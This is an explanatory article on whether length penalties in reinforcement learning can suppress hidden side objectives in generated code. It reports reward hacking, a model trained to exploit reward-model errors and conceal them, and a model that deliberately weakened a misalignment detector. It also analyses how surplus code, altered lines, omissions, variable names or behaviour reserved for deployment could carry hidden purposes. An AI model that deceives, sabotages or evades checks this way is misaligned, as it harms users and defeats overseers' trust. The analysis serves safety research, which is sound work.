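# Length penalties as a defence against unspecified side objectives in code-generating language models

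## What is an unspecified side objective in generated code?

A code-generating language model writes a program to fulfil a request made in ordinary words. Developers mostly judge the program by running tests, which feed it known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. A program can pass every test and still contain things nobody requested. Usually these are clutter, such as a spare helper function or a stray log message. Some are habits the model picked up from a fault in its training. In the worst case they are sabotage, such as a line that copies customer records to an outsider.

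A length penalty is a proposed defence against all of these at once. During training, developers lower the model's reward by an amount that grows with the length of the code it delivers. Any code the task does not need then reduces the reward, even if nobody has thought to look for it.

### Learning from tests

Take a request for a Python function that receives a list of orders and returns the total each customer owes, leaving out cancelled orders. Ten lines are enough:

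```python
def totals_by_customer(orders):
    """Sum what each customer owes, skipping cancelled orders."""
    totals = {}
    for order in orders:
        if order["status"] == "cancelled":
            continue
        name = order["customer"]
        amount = order["price"] * order["quantity"]
        totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + amount
    return totals
```

The request might come with three tests: an empty list should give an empty result, two orders from one customer should be added together, and a cancelled order should add nothing to the total. The function passes all three.

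A model first learns to write code by imitating a very large body of existing text and programs. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. For each request, the model writes several solutions, and the training software runs each one against the tests and assigns it a numerical reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The software then updates the model's internal weights to make high-scoring solutions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

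Luc Feron and a co-author (2026), in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, ran a small version of this loop, on maths problems instead of code. Their model wrote eight answers to each problem, and they measured each answer's reward against the average of the other seven. In symbols, answer $i$ out of $n$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $A_i$ sets how hard the update pushes that answer up or down. Leave aside the length term that was the subject of their study, and suppose that five of the eight answers are right. Each right answer gets 1 − 4/7, about +0.43, and each wrong one gets 0 − 5/7, about −0.71. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem however much the eight answers differ.

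Now consider a longer solution to the same request. The comments mark the additions for the reader and are not part of the code.

```python
import logging                                # added
logger = logging.getLogger(__name__)          # added

def totals_by_customer(orders):
    """Sum what each customer owes, skipping cancelled orders."""
    totals = {}
    for order in orders:
        if order["status"] == "cancelled":
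            continue
        name = order["customer"]
        amount = order["price"] * order["quantity"]
        totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + amount
    logger.info("Totals for %d customers", len(totals))   # added
    return totals
```

The three extra lines harmlessly record how many customers the function handled. They don't affect the reward because the tests compare only the returned totals, which are the same in both versions. The reward would still be 1 if a line that secretly sent the totals to an outside server replaced the log message.

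An ordinary test specifies only what a program returns for one input. It doesn't cover what the program does with other inputs, what it writes to disk or sends over a network, how fast it runs or whether a colleague could read it. Developers can add checks for any of these, but only for the ones they think of. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) treats the general problem as one of misspecification. Nobody can write a reward that captures everything they want, so the best-scoring solutions include some that the developers would reject. Training reinforces those too, because the reward doesn't distinguish them from the others. Sometimes the scoring itself can be bypassed, as in the coding environment of *Steering RL Training*, where a solution can overwrite the function that runs the tests. The order-totalling example doesn't depend on such a flaw, since its tests are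 correct for what they check.

A *side objective* is any goal beyond the task that shapes the generated code, whether the model intends it or training produced it by accident. It is *unspecified* when the reward, tests and instructions don't mention it, so no check covers it. Whether a side objective is unspecified therefore depends on the checks in place. If the developers add a test that fails any program that opens a network connection, sending the totals to a server is no longer an unspecified objective, but writing them to a hidden file still is.

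A stray log message is an "objective" only in a loose sense. The term includes it here because a length penalty is the same for a log message as for equally long code that steals something, so an account of the penalty's effects has to cover both.

### Three origins

Most surplus code probably has no purpose. When training rewards only passing the tests, a redundant input check carries no penalty and occasionally makes a failing solution pass, so training slightly favours keeping such checks. Zhanfeng Mo (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Bloat and Obscurity Is Danger*, gives an extreme example. OpenClaw, an AI agent program, accumulated more than a million lines of AI-generated code, and according to Mo about 4,000 lines could have done the same work. That ratio of 250 to 1 may be exaggerated, since a rewrite that small tends to drop options and error handling that somebody was using, but it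 is plausible that the code was longer than necessary. Models show the same tendency when they repair existing programs and change more than the task requires, which is called over-editing.

A flawed reward can teach a model more specific habits. Tests cannot score everything developers care about, so developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict human ratings, and use its scores as the reward. If the reward model has a quirk, the model being trained can learn habits that the quirk rewards.

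In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and generated 522,670 documents that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, on the documents until it knew the errors well. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them, first from demonstrations and afterwards by reinforcement learning, which rewarded each exploited error. The reinforcement learning also heavily penalised any answer that mentioned errors of this kind, which taught the model to conceal what it was doing.

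Fifteen of the 47 trained errors concern code. The invented reward models give higher scores to Python variables in camelCase, although the convention is snake_case, to HTML elements inside several redundant wrappers, and to SQL queries that fetch every column with `SELECT *`. They give lower scores to Bash scripts that use functions. The HTML wrappers make the code longer, while `SELECT *` usually makes it shorter. In one training transcript, the user wants a function that sums the multiples of 3 and 5 in an array. The model's answer is correct and six lines long, and it names its variable `totalSum`, which anyone who knows about the habit would recognise but which adds no lines.

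When given an opportunity, the original Haiku showed the trained behaviours 23% of the time by coincidence, and the finished model showed them 37% of the time. Exploitation of the five errors that the researchers had held back from this second stage rose more, from 17% to 45%, although the model had never been rewarded for it. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just a list of tricks. When asked questions designed to expose this objective, the model discussed the errors in 39% of answers before the secrecy training and 3% after.

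The evidence for code is thinner than the count of fifteen errors suggests, because the averages pool programming with recipes and travel advice, and none of the five held-back errors involves code. Calling the trained habits unspecified also needs a qualification, since the researchers wrote them into the reward. They are unspecified only to someone who does not know what the reward contains, which is the position the experiment was meant to simulate. The held-back errors fit the definition without this qualification.

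The experiment also illustrates why a defence that needs no detection would be attractive. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded, but the one that could only send it messages did not. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Two questioning techniques that had extracted some information from the original got almost nothing from the rebuilt model after its own secrecy training. The researchers released the rebuilt model and its training data, so others can use it to test a length penalty on a concealed habit.

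Deliberate sabotage is the origin of side objectives that worries people most, and the one with the fewest examples. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a model that learned to cheat in some of the company's real training environments for coding. When it learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals and to cooperate with bad actors. When the researchers set it to work on the code of their own project, it wrote a tool for detecting its own misalignment (aims its developers did not want) and deliberately made the tool much less effective than it could have been. This example comes from a single experimental model, but it weakens the case for length penalties, because a bad detector need not be any longer than a good one.

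It is often impossible to tell from the finished code where a side objective came from. The log message in the order-totalling function could simply be unnecessary, it could result from a reward model that gives higher scores to professional-looking code, or it could be a first step towards getting customer data out of the program. The difference would matter a great deal to a reviewer. A length penalty is appealing because it penalises the line without anyone first having to determine why it is there.

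### Which length?

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning is often many times longer than the answer. The defence concerns the length of the delivered code, but many published penalties also count the reasoning, because they are meant to save money and every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time to generate. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* also adds the two lengths together.

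Side objectives in code are affected very differently by a length penalty that counts only the code and one that also counts the reasoning. The three added lines take perhaps thirty tokens, and the original function about ninety, so the code has grown by a third. If the model also wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the total has grown by only about one per cent, and slightly shorter reasoning would more than offset the added lines. A penalty on the combined count can therefore shrink a model's output drastically without removing the surplus code. Studies of such penalties provide considerable evidence about how models respond to length penalties, but only indirect evidence about what happens to the code.

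Another worry is that shortening the reasoning will make the model leave out things a human overseer would want to read. Feron and his co-author tested this with multiple-choice questions that contained a planted hint. They found that the penalised models were instead more likely to acknowledge in their reasoning that they had relied on the hint. The researchers could not explain this result, and it has no direct bearing on what a model puts into a program.

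### Where the idea comes from

The proposal seems to have no founding paper. It circulates as an informal suggestion that if unwanted behaviour takes extra code, developers could penalise code length. Related ideas are easier to trace in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

The closest earlier work is probably Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018), which concerns circuits (networks of simple logic gates) rather than written programs. Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so currently serves them. His intuition is that it could not, because a daemon has to work out whether to perform well, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just perform well. He presents this argument as very informal and notes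 that it would be hard to prove, because the daemon's reasoning might be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure could remove it to produce the smaller circuit. Later contributors argued that even a minimal circuit could contain a daemon, because the most compact way to solve a problem may be to run a learning process, which may itself produce one.

Reasoning about circuits does not transfer easily to generated code. Christiano's question concerns an agenda inside the circuit being minimized, whereas a code model's agenda would be in the model, and the length penalty applies to the code it writes. The model could therefore write shorter programs without changing its aims.

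Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "schemer" for a model that fakes good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. The report considers whether schemers might be at a disadvantage in training because they have to do extra reasoning that an honest model can skip. In the comments under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post about how training favours some patterns of thought over others, one reader objects that slowness can hurt a pattern only if it lowers the reward. The reply grants the point for some cases and gives a length penalty as the example. A length penalty on code can likewise discourage an addition only by lowering the reward.

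The closest explicit proposal for code is Mo's *AI-Generated Code Bloat and Obscurity Is Danger*, which recommends rewarding a coding model only when its solution is correct, concise, simple and clear enough for a much weaker model to follow, and using measures such as lines of code and the share of dead code to shape the reward. Mo's reason is that reviewers have limited attention. Nobody reads a 40,000-line submission properly, so a backdoor in it is likely to survive, whereas someone might notice it in 400 lines. The informal proposal is more ambitious, because the length penalty is supposed to keep the backdoor out even if nobody reads the code.

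## Why would charging for length suppress an objective nobody has named?

A length penalty can work on code that nobody reads because it depends only on a count. Let $C$ be the correctness reward (1 if the code passes every test, 0 if it doesn't), $L$ the number of tokens in the delivered code, and $\lambda$ the penalty weight, meaning the reward that each token costs. The total reward is

$$r = C - \lambda L$$

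If two solutions both pass the tests and one is $n$ tokens longer, its reward is $\lambda n$ lower, whatever the extra tokens are for.

The order-totalling function is about 90 tokens long, and the version with the log message is about 120. With $\lambda = 0.001$, their rewards are 0.91 and 0.88.

A gap of 0.03 can still affect training, because training compares solutions within a group. Suppose the model writes eight passing solutions and two contain the log message. Without a penalty, all eight advantages are zero. With the penalty, each of the six clean solutions gets about +0.009 and each of the two logging solutions gets about −0.026, so the update makes logging slightly less likely. Many training methods also divide the advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, which magnifies a small gap when nothing else separates the solutions.

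### When the surplus pays for itself

That calculation assumes that the extra lines earn nothing. If the reward has a flaw, they may earn something. Call that amount $v$. Adding the lines then changes the reward by

$$\Delta r = v - \lambda n$$

and training discourages them only when $\lambda n$ exceeds $v$. Suppose a reward model gives 0.05 extra to any code that logs its activity. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the log message costs 0.03 and earns 0.05, so training teaches the model to log more. The weight has to exceed 0.05/30, about 0.0017 per token, before logging becomes a loss.

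*Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2023) describes a search procedure that favoured programs with more comments. A bonus for each comment alone would have filled the code with repeated, meaningless comment lines, so the procedure also included a term that favoured short code.

The same inequality appears in engineering advice. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, warns that when the objective is a score minus a weighted penalty, the system may get a higher total by ignoring the constraint. It recommends a much larger weight and, if that fails, an explicit rule in the instructions. When the side objective is unspecified, only the larger weight is available, because nobody knows what rule to write.

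*HACKTRACE* (2026) tested a related penalty, applied to detected test-cheating instead of length, and found that it suppressed cheating only when it was strong. At a weight of 1, prolonged training with the study's own detector reduced cheating to 0.0%, compared with 50.9% with a rival detector based on self-reports. At a weight of 0.5, the study's detector did worse than the rival.

Raising the weight too far can give a short wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. For example, a stub that returns an empty result for every input takes about 12 tokens. The table gives the rewards at three weights, assuming that the stub fails the test suite and gets no partial credit for any tests it passes.

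| Solution | Tokens | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no surplus | 90 | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| Correct, with log message | 120 | 0.88 | 0.76 | −0.80 |
| The same, with a bonus of 0.05 for logging | 120 | 0.93 | 0.81 | −0.75 |
| Stub | 12 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

With the biased reward model, the version with logging has the top score at the lowest weight, the clean function at the middle weight and the stub at the highest weight. The stub outscores the clean function once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/78, about 0.013, so the usable weights here run from 0.0017 to 0.013.

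Partial credit narrows the range of workable penalty weights. *MONA* (2025), a study of multi-step reward hacking, used a penalty of 0.002 per character, which took between 0.2 and 1.0 off the reward for typical answers. The test reward was the fraction of tests passed. At those rates the clean function, at about 360 characters, would earn about 0.29 and the logging version 0.07. The stub passes the empty-list test and would earn 0.24. If the test for cancelled orders happens to contain no other order, the stub passes that too and earns 0.58, twice the reward of the right answer. The tasks in *MONA* were different and may not have allowed such a short stub, but a weight that looks reasonable can easily favour a wrong answer.

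On hard tasks, a length penalty on every answer can also teach the model to give up quickly, because when all eight attempts fail, the shortest failure gets the best advantage. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, avoids this by penalizing length only in successful runs, so every failure gets zero regardless of its length.

Sometimes any weight high enough to suppress a side objective is also high enough to favour a stub over correct code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge whether solutions to programming-contest problems were correct, with and without the comment "correct code" inserted at the top. GPT-4o accepted 36.9% of the wrong Python solutions without the comment and 49.0% with it. Across three commercial models and four programming languages, the increase ranged from about 7 to 19 percentage points.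 These were 2025 judges, and nobody was training a model against them. But if such a judge supplied the reward, the comment would raise a wrong solution's average reward by about 0.12 while adding about four tokens. Cancelling that gain would need a weight of 0.03, more than twice the weight at which the stub beats the correct function. Developers could delete all comments before judging, but only if they had already thought of comments as a possible problem.

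A length penalty suppresses an addition when its weight exceeds the reward the addition gains per token, so for the same gain, longer additions are easier to suppress. Moon and colleagues also inserted a function that the program never calls, about 220 characters long in the Python solutions. This made Gemini 2.0 Flash accept 6.7 points more of the wrong solutions. If those characters make 55 tokens, a penalty weight just above 0.0012 would cancel the gain. GPT-4o instead accepted fewer Python solutions, right or wrong, so with that judge $v$ would be negative and the unused function would lose reward even without a penalty.

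### What training has to compare

If all eight solutions contain the log message, the penalty applies to it in all of them and can't train the model to omit it, though it may train the model to shorten it. Some sampled solutions must therefore lack the addition, but they can be rare. If the model omits the message once in a hundred solutions, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one solution without it, which is enough over a long training run.

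The training procedure can discard such comparisons. Before applying the length penalty, *FrogNano* drops groups in which every attempt has the same task result, so the group of eight passing solutions described above would never reach the update. A penalty applied this way has no effect on surplus code in tasks the model always solves, which are probably the tasks where it has the most room to add it.

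The difference also has to stand out from the ordinary variation in length between solutions to the same request, which name variables, arrange loops and handle errors differently. If this variation has a standard deviation of 40 tokens, a 30-token difference reaches twice its standard error after about 14 solutions of each sort. If $L$ also counts the reasoning and the standard deviation is 400, it takes about 1,400 of each. A habit that recurs in thousands of requests will show up in the average either way, but a backdoor that the model writes for one unusual request may not.

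### Additions, substitutions and omissions

The formula for $\Delta r$ holds whether the change in length is positive, negative or zero. A side objective is *additive* if it needs extra code, as the log message does. For an additive objective, $n$ is positive, so the penalty discourages it.

A *substitutive* side objective replaces a line with a different one of about the same length. In the order-totalling function, the line that skips cancelled orders could become

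```python
        if order["status"] != "confirmed":
```

If every order in the tests is either confirmed or cancelled, the function still passes. In use, it would also leave out orders marked pending or shipped, so the customers would appear to owe less than they do. The new line has as many characters as the old one, so $n$ is zero and changing the penalty weight has no effect. Many places in code allow edits like this. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) points out that tiny edits can turn correct code into incorrect code, and that practical tests often cover only part of what matters.

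Leaving code out makes $n$ negative. Suppose the developers had forgotten to test for cancelled orders. Deleting the two lines that skip them would shorten the code by about a dozen tokens, and the company would charge customers for orders they had cancelled. With $\lambda = 0.002$, the deletion raises the reward by about 0.024 even if $v$ is zero. A side objective that involves leaving code out is *subtractive*, and the length penalty rewards it. The penalty can even create such an objective, since it rewards dropping the check even if the model had no prior tendency to do so. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports examples of laziness and shortcuts in penalised models, though none that its authors found very concerning.

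The habits that Marks and colleagues trained into Claude 3.5 Haiku affect length in different ways. Redundant HTML wrappers add code, camelCase names replace other names, and `SELECT *` usually shortens a query. Whether a habit adds length also depends on the unit. Moon and colleagues found that replacing variable names with random letters made judges accept more wrong code, and that the effect grew with the length of the names. Longer names add characters and usually tokens but not lines, so a penalty on lines of code wouldn't discourage them.

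A program can often achieve the same aim in more than one way. To steal data, it might add a network call or change the address in an existing one. Penalising the added call makes the changed address relatively more attractive. *HACKTRACE* shows how readily training can find a route that a penalty misses. One of its penalties relied on a detector that scored solutions by the words in them. At first the detector scored a cheating solution higher than an honest one 96% of the time. After 240 training steps this had fallen to 14%, the cheating solutions had lost most of their comments, and 46% of passing solutions cheated. Rewording alone would not get around a length penalty, because different words of the same length receive the same penalty, but changing an address instead of adding a call would.

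### Code the model never writes in training

Suppose a model adds the data-stealing lines only when the surrounding files appear to belong to a bank, and no training task looks like that. Its training solutions are as short as those of a model that never adds the lines, and they get the same reward. In general, if a fraction $q$ of training solutions contain the addition, its average effect on reward is $q(v - \lambda n)$. When $q$ is zero, this effect is zero for any penalty weight $\lambda$.

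The effect of a length penalty depends on where the condition is checked. If the generated program itself checks whether it is running at a bank, the check and the lines it guards are present during training, and the penalty applies to every token of them. If the model makes the check before deciding what to write, the delivered code contains no trace of it. The extra reasoning that might handicap a daemon or a schemer doesn't reduce the reward here, because the model's internal computation isn't part of $L$.

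Very rare additions are almost as hard for a length penalty to suppress. If the model includes an addition in one of every 10,000 solutions and training samples 8,000, the addition will probably appear once or not at all. In a million solutions delivered to users, it would appear about a hundred times.

A general habit of brevity might still carry over from training to situations that training never covered. This is plausible for clutter, since Haiku used scoring errors it had never been rewarded for using, which suggests that training can spread a habit well beyond the cases it rewards. But the possibility of carry-over is a weak reason to trust a model that distinguishes training from use, because such a model can be brief only during training.

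### How much choice does a short program leave?

If the penalty works as intended, the model's solutions are close to the shortest possible. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs, gives a precise answer to how much such a solution could contain besides the task.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an output $x$ given an input $y$, written $K(x|y)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$ from $y$ on a fixed general-purpose computer. Here $y$ is the list of test inputs and $x$ is the list of correct outputs. The programs must be *self-delimiting*, which means that each program's own bits determine where it ends, so no valid program is the beginning of another.

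Now imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program $p$ of length $|p|$ comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. The probability of getting any program that turns $y$ into $x$ is therefore

$$Q(x|y) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,y)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $U(p,y)$ is what the computer outputs when it runs $p$ on $y$. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, explains why the programs must be self-delimiting: otherwise the corresponding sum over all halting programs would be infinite.

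The shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K(x|y)}$, so $Q$ is at least that large. Leonid Levin's coding theorem establishes that it can't be much larger. There is a constant $d$, the same for every $x$ and $y$, such that

$$Q(x|y) \le 2^{-K(x|y)+d}$$

Levin's original result has no input $y$. Vitányi gave a full proof of the version with an input after finding that several publications referred to it but none in English proved it.

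The bound on choice follows quickly. Let $N$ be the number of programs that produce $x$ from $y$ and are at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest. Each contributes at least $2^{-(K(x|y)+c)}$ to the sum, so

$$N \cdot 2^{-(K(x|y)+c)} \le Q(x|y) \le 2^{-K(x|y)+d}$$

and therefore $N \le 2^{c+d}$. Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, gives the number as roughly $2^c$ and calls the result Occam's razor, because it makes the nearly shortest programs for an output essentially unique.

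A program with $c$ surplus bits leaves about $c$ bits of choice. A programmer writing $K + c$ bits could make $K + c$ free binary decisions if the code didn't have to produce the right outputs, but that requirement determines all but about $c$ of them. A model trying to leak a 200-bit password through its code would need roughly 200 surplus bits under any encoding scheme, including one nobody else knows. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that short code has little room for hidden purposes.

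This is less comforting than it seems, partly because nobody can measure the slack. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves that no program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That short program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, a contradiction. Chaitin adds that a mathematical theory whose axioms and rules take $N$ bits to write down can't prove that a program much longer than $N$ bits is the shortest for its output. Developers who find a shorter solution learn that there was slack, but failing to find one doesn't show that there was none. Chaitin himself believes that algorithmic information theory has no practical applications.

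The constant $d$ is also a problem because it depends on the chosen computer or programming language, and the theorem doesn't limit its size. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* compares program lengths in LISP and Python and notes that the constant separating them may be large. It stops mattering for long enough strings, but ten-line functions are too short for that. Chaitin gives a constant of 432 bits in his version of LISP for a different result, about combining two programs into one. That is 54 characters of ordinary text, about the length of the line that writes the log message. If $d$ were similar, the bound would allow an extra line's worth of choice even at zero slack.

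In practice, length penalties count tokens rather than bits of information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry nearly 17 bits, so thirty surplus tokens could carry about 500. Even without surplus tokens, the model can choose between variable names. The order-totalling function has four local variables, and if each could take any of 1,024 one-token names, the choice of names would hold 40 bits without lowering the reward. Different names don't change what the function does, but they could carry a message to somebody who knew how to read them.

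The bound also covers only the outputs on the test inputs. The version of the function that keeps only confirmed orders produces the same outputs on those inputs as the correct version, so both belong to the set that the theorem counts. With only three tests, the shortest passing program may well be one that recognises the test cases and is wrong on all other inputs. More tests help, but no general procedure can decide whether a given program computes the intended function. This follows from Rice's theorem, a standard result that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* also proves.

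*Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, an essay by Evan Hubinger, goes further, arguing that the shortest program for a sufficiently complex task is unlikely to be safe. Many powerful search procedures and many goals have short descriptions, and people wouldn't want most of those goals. A short program could therefore be a search procedure with a bad goal, much like the daemon in *Open question*. The essay cautions that this argument doesn't apply directly to real machine-learning systems, and it has little bearing on a function that adds up orders. But it does undermine the assumption that a program with no surplus code must be harmless.

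Finally, the bound limits how much choice the model has, but not how much damage a choice can do. One bit is enough to decide whether a permission check returns `True` or `False` for an unrecognised user. If no test includes such a user, both versions pass at the same length, but the one that returns `True` gives access to every unrecognised user.

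## How are length penalties built, and do they cut unneeded code?

The coding theorem limits what a model can hide in code that is close to the shortest possible. Whether training gets the code close to that length depends on how developers write the penalty. Few use the plain $r = C - \lambda L$. Most published designs compare each solution's length with that of other solutions to the same request, or measure how much of an existing program the model changed instead of how long the result is.

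### Why output grows without a penalty

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the final result is the same for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000. Such a reward does nothing to discourage longer output, but this doesn't explain why output grows.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the growth to the arithmetic of training. They analyse proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method that averages its loss over all the tokens in an answer. Let $T$ be the number of tokens, $R$ the final reward minus the reward that the training software expected just before the end, and $g$ a smoothing constant, usually 0.95. Apart from an error term, the average loss is proportional to

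$$-\frac{R}{T(1-g)}$$

Training adjusts the model to lower the loss. For a wrong answer, $R$ is negative and the loss is positive, so doubling the answer's length halves the loss. For a right answer, the loss is negative, and a shorter answer makes it more negative. Wrong answers therefore push the model towards longer answers and right answers push it towards shorter ones, even though the reward has no length term.

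Fatemi and his co-authors trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as its answers grew longer. They derive a similar effect for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the others in its group and divides by the spread of their rewards. When an answer scores below the group's average, GRPO lowers the probability of stopping where that answer stopped.

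The analysis concerns reasoning text. Applied to code, it would predict longer output on tasks the model mostly fails and shorter output on tasks it mostly solves. The best evidence from code doesn't fit that neatly. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained models to repair faulty programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and rewarded them only for correctness. They measured each repair by its edit cost,

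$$D_{EC}(X, Y) = \frac{D(X, Y)}{|X|}$$

where $X$ is the faulty program, $Y$ is the repaired one and $|X|$ is the number of lines in $X$. $D$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions (of whole lines, in this case) that turn one program into the other. As training continued, the models repaired more programs correctly and their edit cost climbed past 0.6, equivalent to changing six lines in every ten. Ke and colleagues think the models were learning to hit on a working program by rewriting most of it, without finding the fault.

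A bigger edit can produce shorter code. In one of their examples, a 20-line function rounds halves in the wrong direction. The model trained on correctness alone replaced it with a 10-line version that still gets negative halves wrong. If the tests had missed that error, a length penalty would have favoured the rewrite over the proper repair, which changes two lines and keeps the other 18. An edit penalty would favour the proper repair, because its edit cost is 0.1, while the rewrite's is at least 0.5 because ten lines are gone.

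### Penalties on the length of the answer

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses the design closest to $\lambda L$. It deducts $\alpha L / L_{\max}$ from the reward, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum response length and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength, so each token lowers the reward by $\alpha / L_{\max}$. Reasoning models need a large $L_{\max}$, which makes the penalty per token of code very small. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a limit of 16,000 tokens, the 30-token log message in the order-totalling function would lower the reward by about 0.001. To outweigh the 0.05 bonus from the biased reward model, $\alpha$ would have to be about fifty times as high.

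Truncation, a still cruder method, cuts off any answer that reaches a fixed length and gives unfinished answers no reward. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) reports that truncation shortened output by over 70% on reasoning tasks, with better accuracy than earlier methods, after the researchers improved the rest of the training procedure. It attributes the accuracy losses in earlier work to poor optimization rather than crude penalties. Shorter output reduces computing costs, but truncation offers little defence against side objectives because it does not penalize surplus code below the limit.

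*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) introduced a more careful design, in which only correct answers pay and the price depends on the other answers to the same prompt:

$$R = c\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr), \qquad z = \frac{L - \operatorname{mean}(L)}{\operatorname{std}(L)}$$

$c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the length of the whole response, including reasoning. According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), which compares this penalty with others, the mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same prompt. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the reward, from which the training software then computes the advantages.

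Suppose only tokens in the delivered code count toward length, and that six of eight correct solutions to the order-totalling request have 90 tokens while the two with the log message have 120. The values of $z$ are then −0.58 and 1.73, and $\sigma(z)$ is 0.36 and 0.85. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the reward is 0.93 for the clean solutions and 0.83 for the logging ones, a gap about three times as large as the plain penalty produced at $\lambda = 0.001$.

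Unlike the plain penalty, this design rewards every correct answer more than every wrong one as long as $\alpha$ stays below 1, so a 12-token stub that fails the tests can't outscore the real function. Restricting the penalty to correct answers can also make training more stable, although *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* describes the reason as an open question.

The length penalty cannot exceed $\alpha$, so an addition that raises the reward by more than $\alpha$ is still worth including, however long it is. The penalty can also be the same regardless of how much longer a solution is. When one of eight correct solutions is longer than the rest and the other seven have equal lengths, $z$ is 2.65 for the long one and −0.38 for the others, whether the surplus is 3 tokens or 3,000, so a stray comment would lose as much reward as a routine that uploads the customer database.

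Ordinary variation in length between solutions weakens the penalty further. If the standard deviation is 40 tokens, 30 surplus tokens move $z$ by 0.75 and lower the reward by at most $0.19\alpha$. Cancelling the 0.05 bonus for logging then requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.27, which is feasible. If the count includes the reasoning and the standard deviation is 400, the same 30 tokens lower the reward by at most $0.019\alpha$. Cancelling the bonus would then require an $\alpha$ of about 2.7, but the design only allows values below 1. A developer who uses this formula to suppress side objectives therefore has to exclude the reasoning from the count.

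A correct answer can still get a negative advantage, as it can under the plain penalty. A defence against side objectives needs this effect, but researchers who care mainly about accuracy may not want it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes an alternative, DRPO, which gives every correct response a positive weight and shorter ones a larger weight. Training with DRPO would therefore still reinforce correct code that contains the log message, but less than correct code without it.

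### Penalties on the size of an edit

When the model is changing an existing program, developers can penalise the size of the change instead of the length of the resulting program. This also penalises substitutive and subtractive side objectives when they alter code that the task could have left alone. The penalty may be tiny, since changing a comparison takes only a token or two, and this method doesn't protect code that the model writes from scratch.

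Ke and colleagues use nearly the same formula as *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, with edit cost in place of length:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \mathcal{T}\,\beta\,\sigma(z_i) & \text{if repair } i \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

The value $z_i$ compares the edit cost of repair $i$ with those of the other correct repairs in its group. The switch $\mathcal{T}$ is 1 when a large enough share of the group is correct and 0 otherwise, so the penalty stays off for tasks the model still often fails. GRPO uses $R_i$ directly as its reward, and computing $R_i$ doesn't require knowing the right repair. The edit cost is divided by program length, but this doesn't affect the reward because all repairs in a group start from the same faulty program. The division scales the mean and spread of their edit costs by the same factor, which cancels out of $z_i$.

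A model generated the training data by inserting errors into correct programs. It produced 32 variants for each task, and the four least alike were kept. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model. A repair counts as minimal if it passes the tests and its edit cost is no greater than that of the reference repair.

| Training | Python: passes | Python: passes and is minimal | Verilog: passes | Verilog: passes and is minimal |
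|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness reward only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The Python result is more convincing because the test programs come from a separate benchmark whose errors people inserted by hand. In Verilog, the training and test programs come from the same source, and language models inserted the errors in both, which probably inflates the 68.1%. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters improved only from 34.1% to 37.4% on the minimal measure in Verilog.

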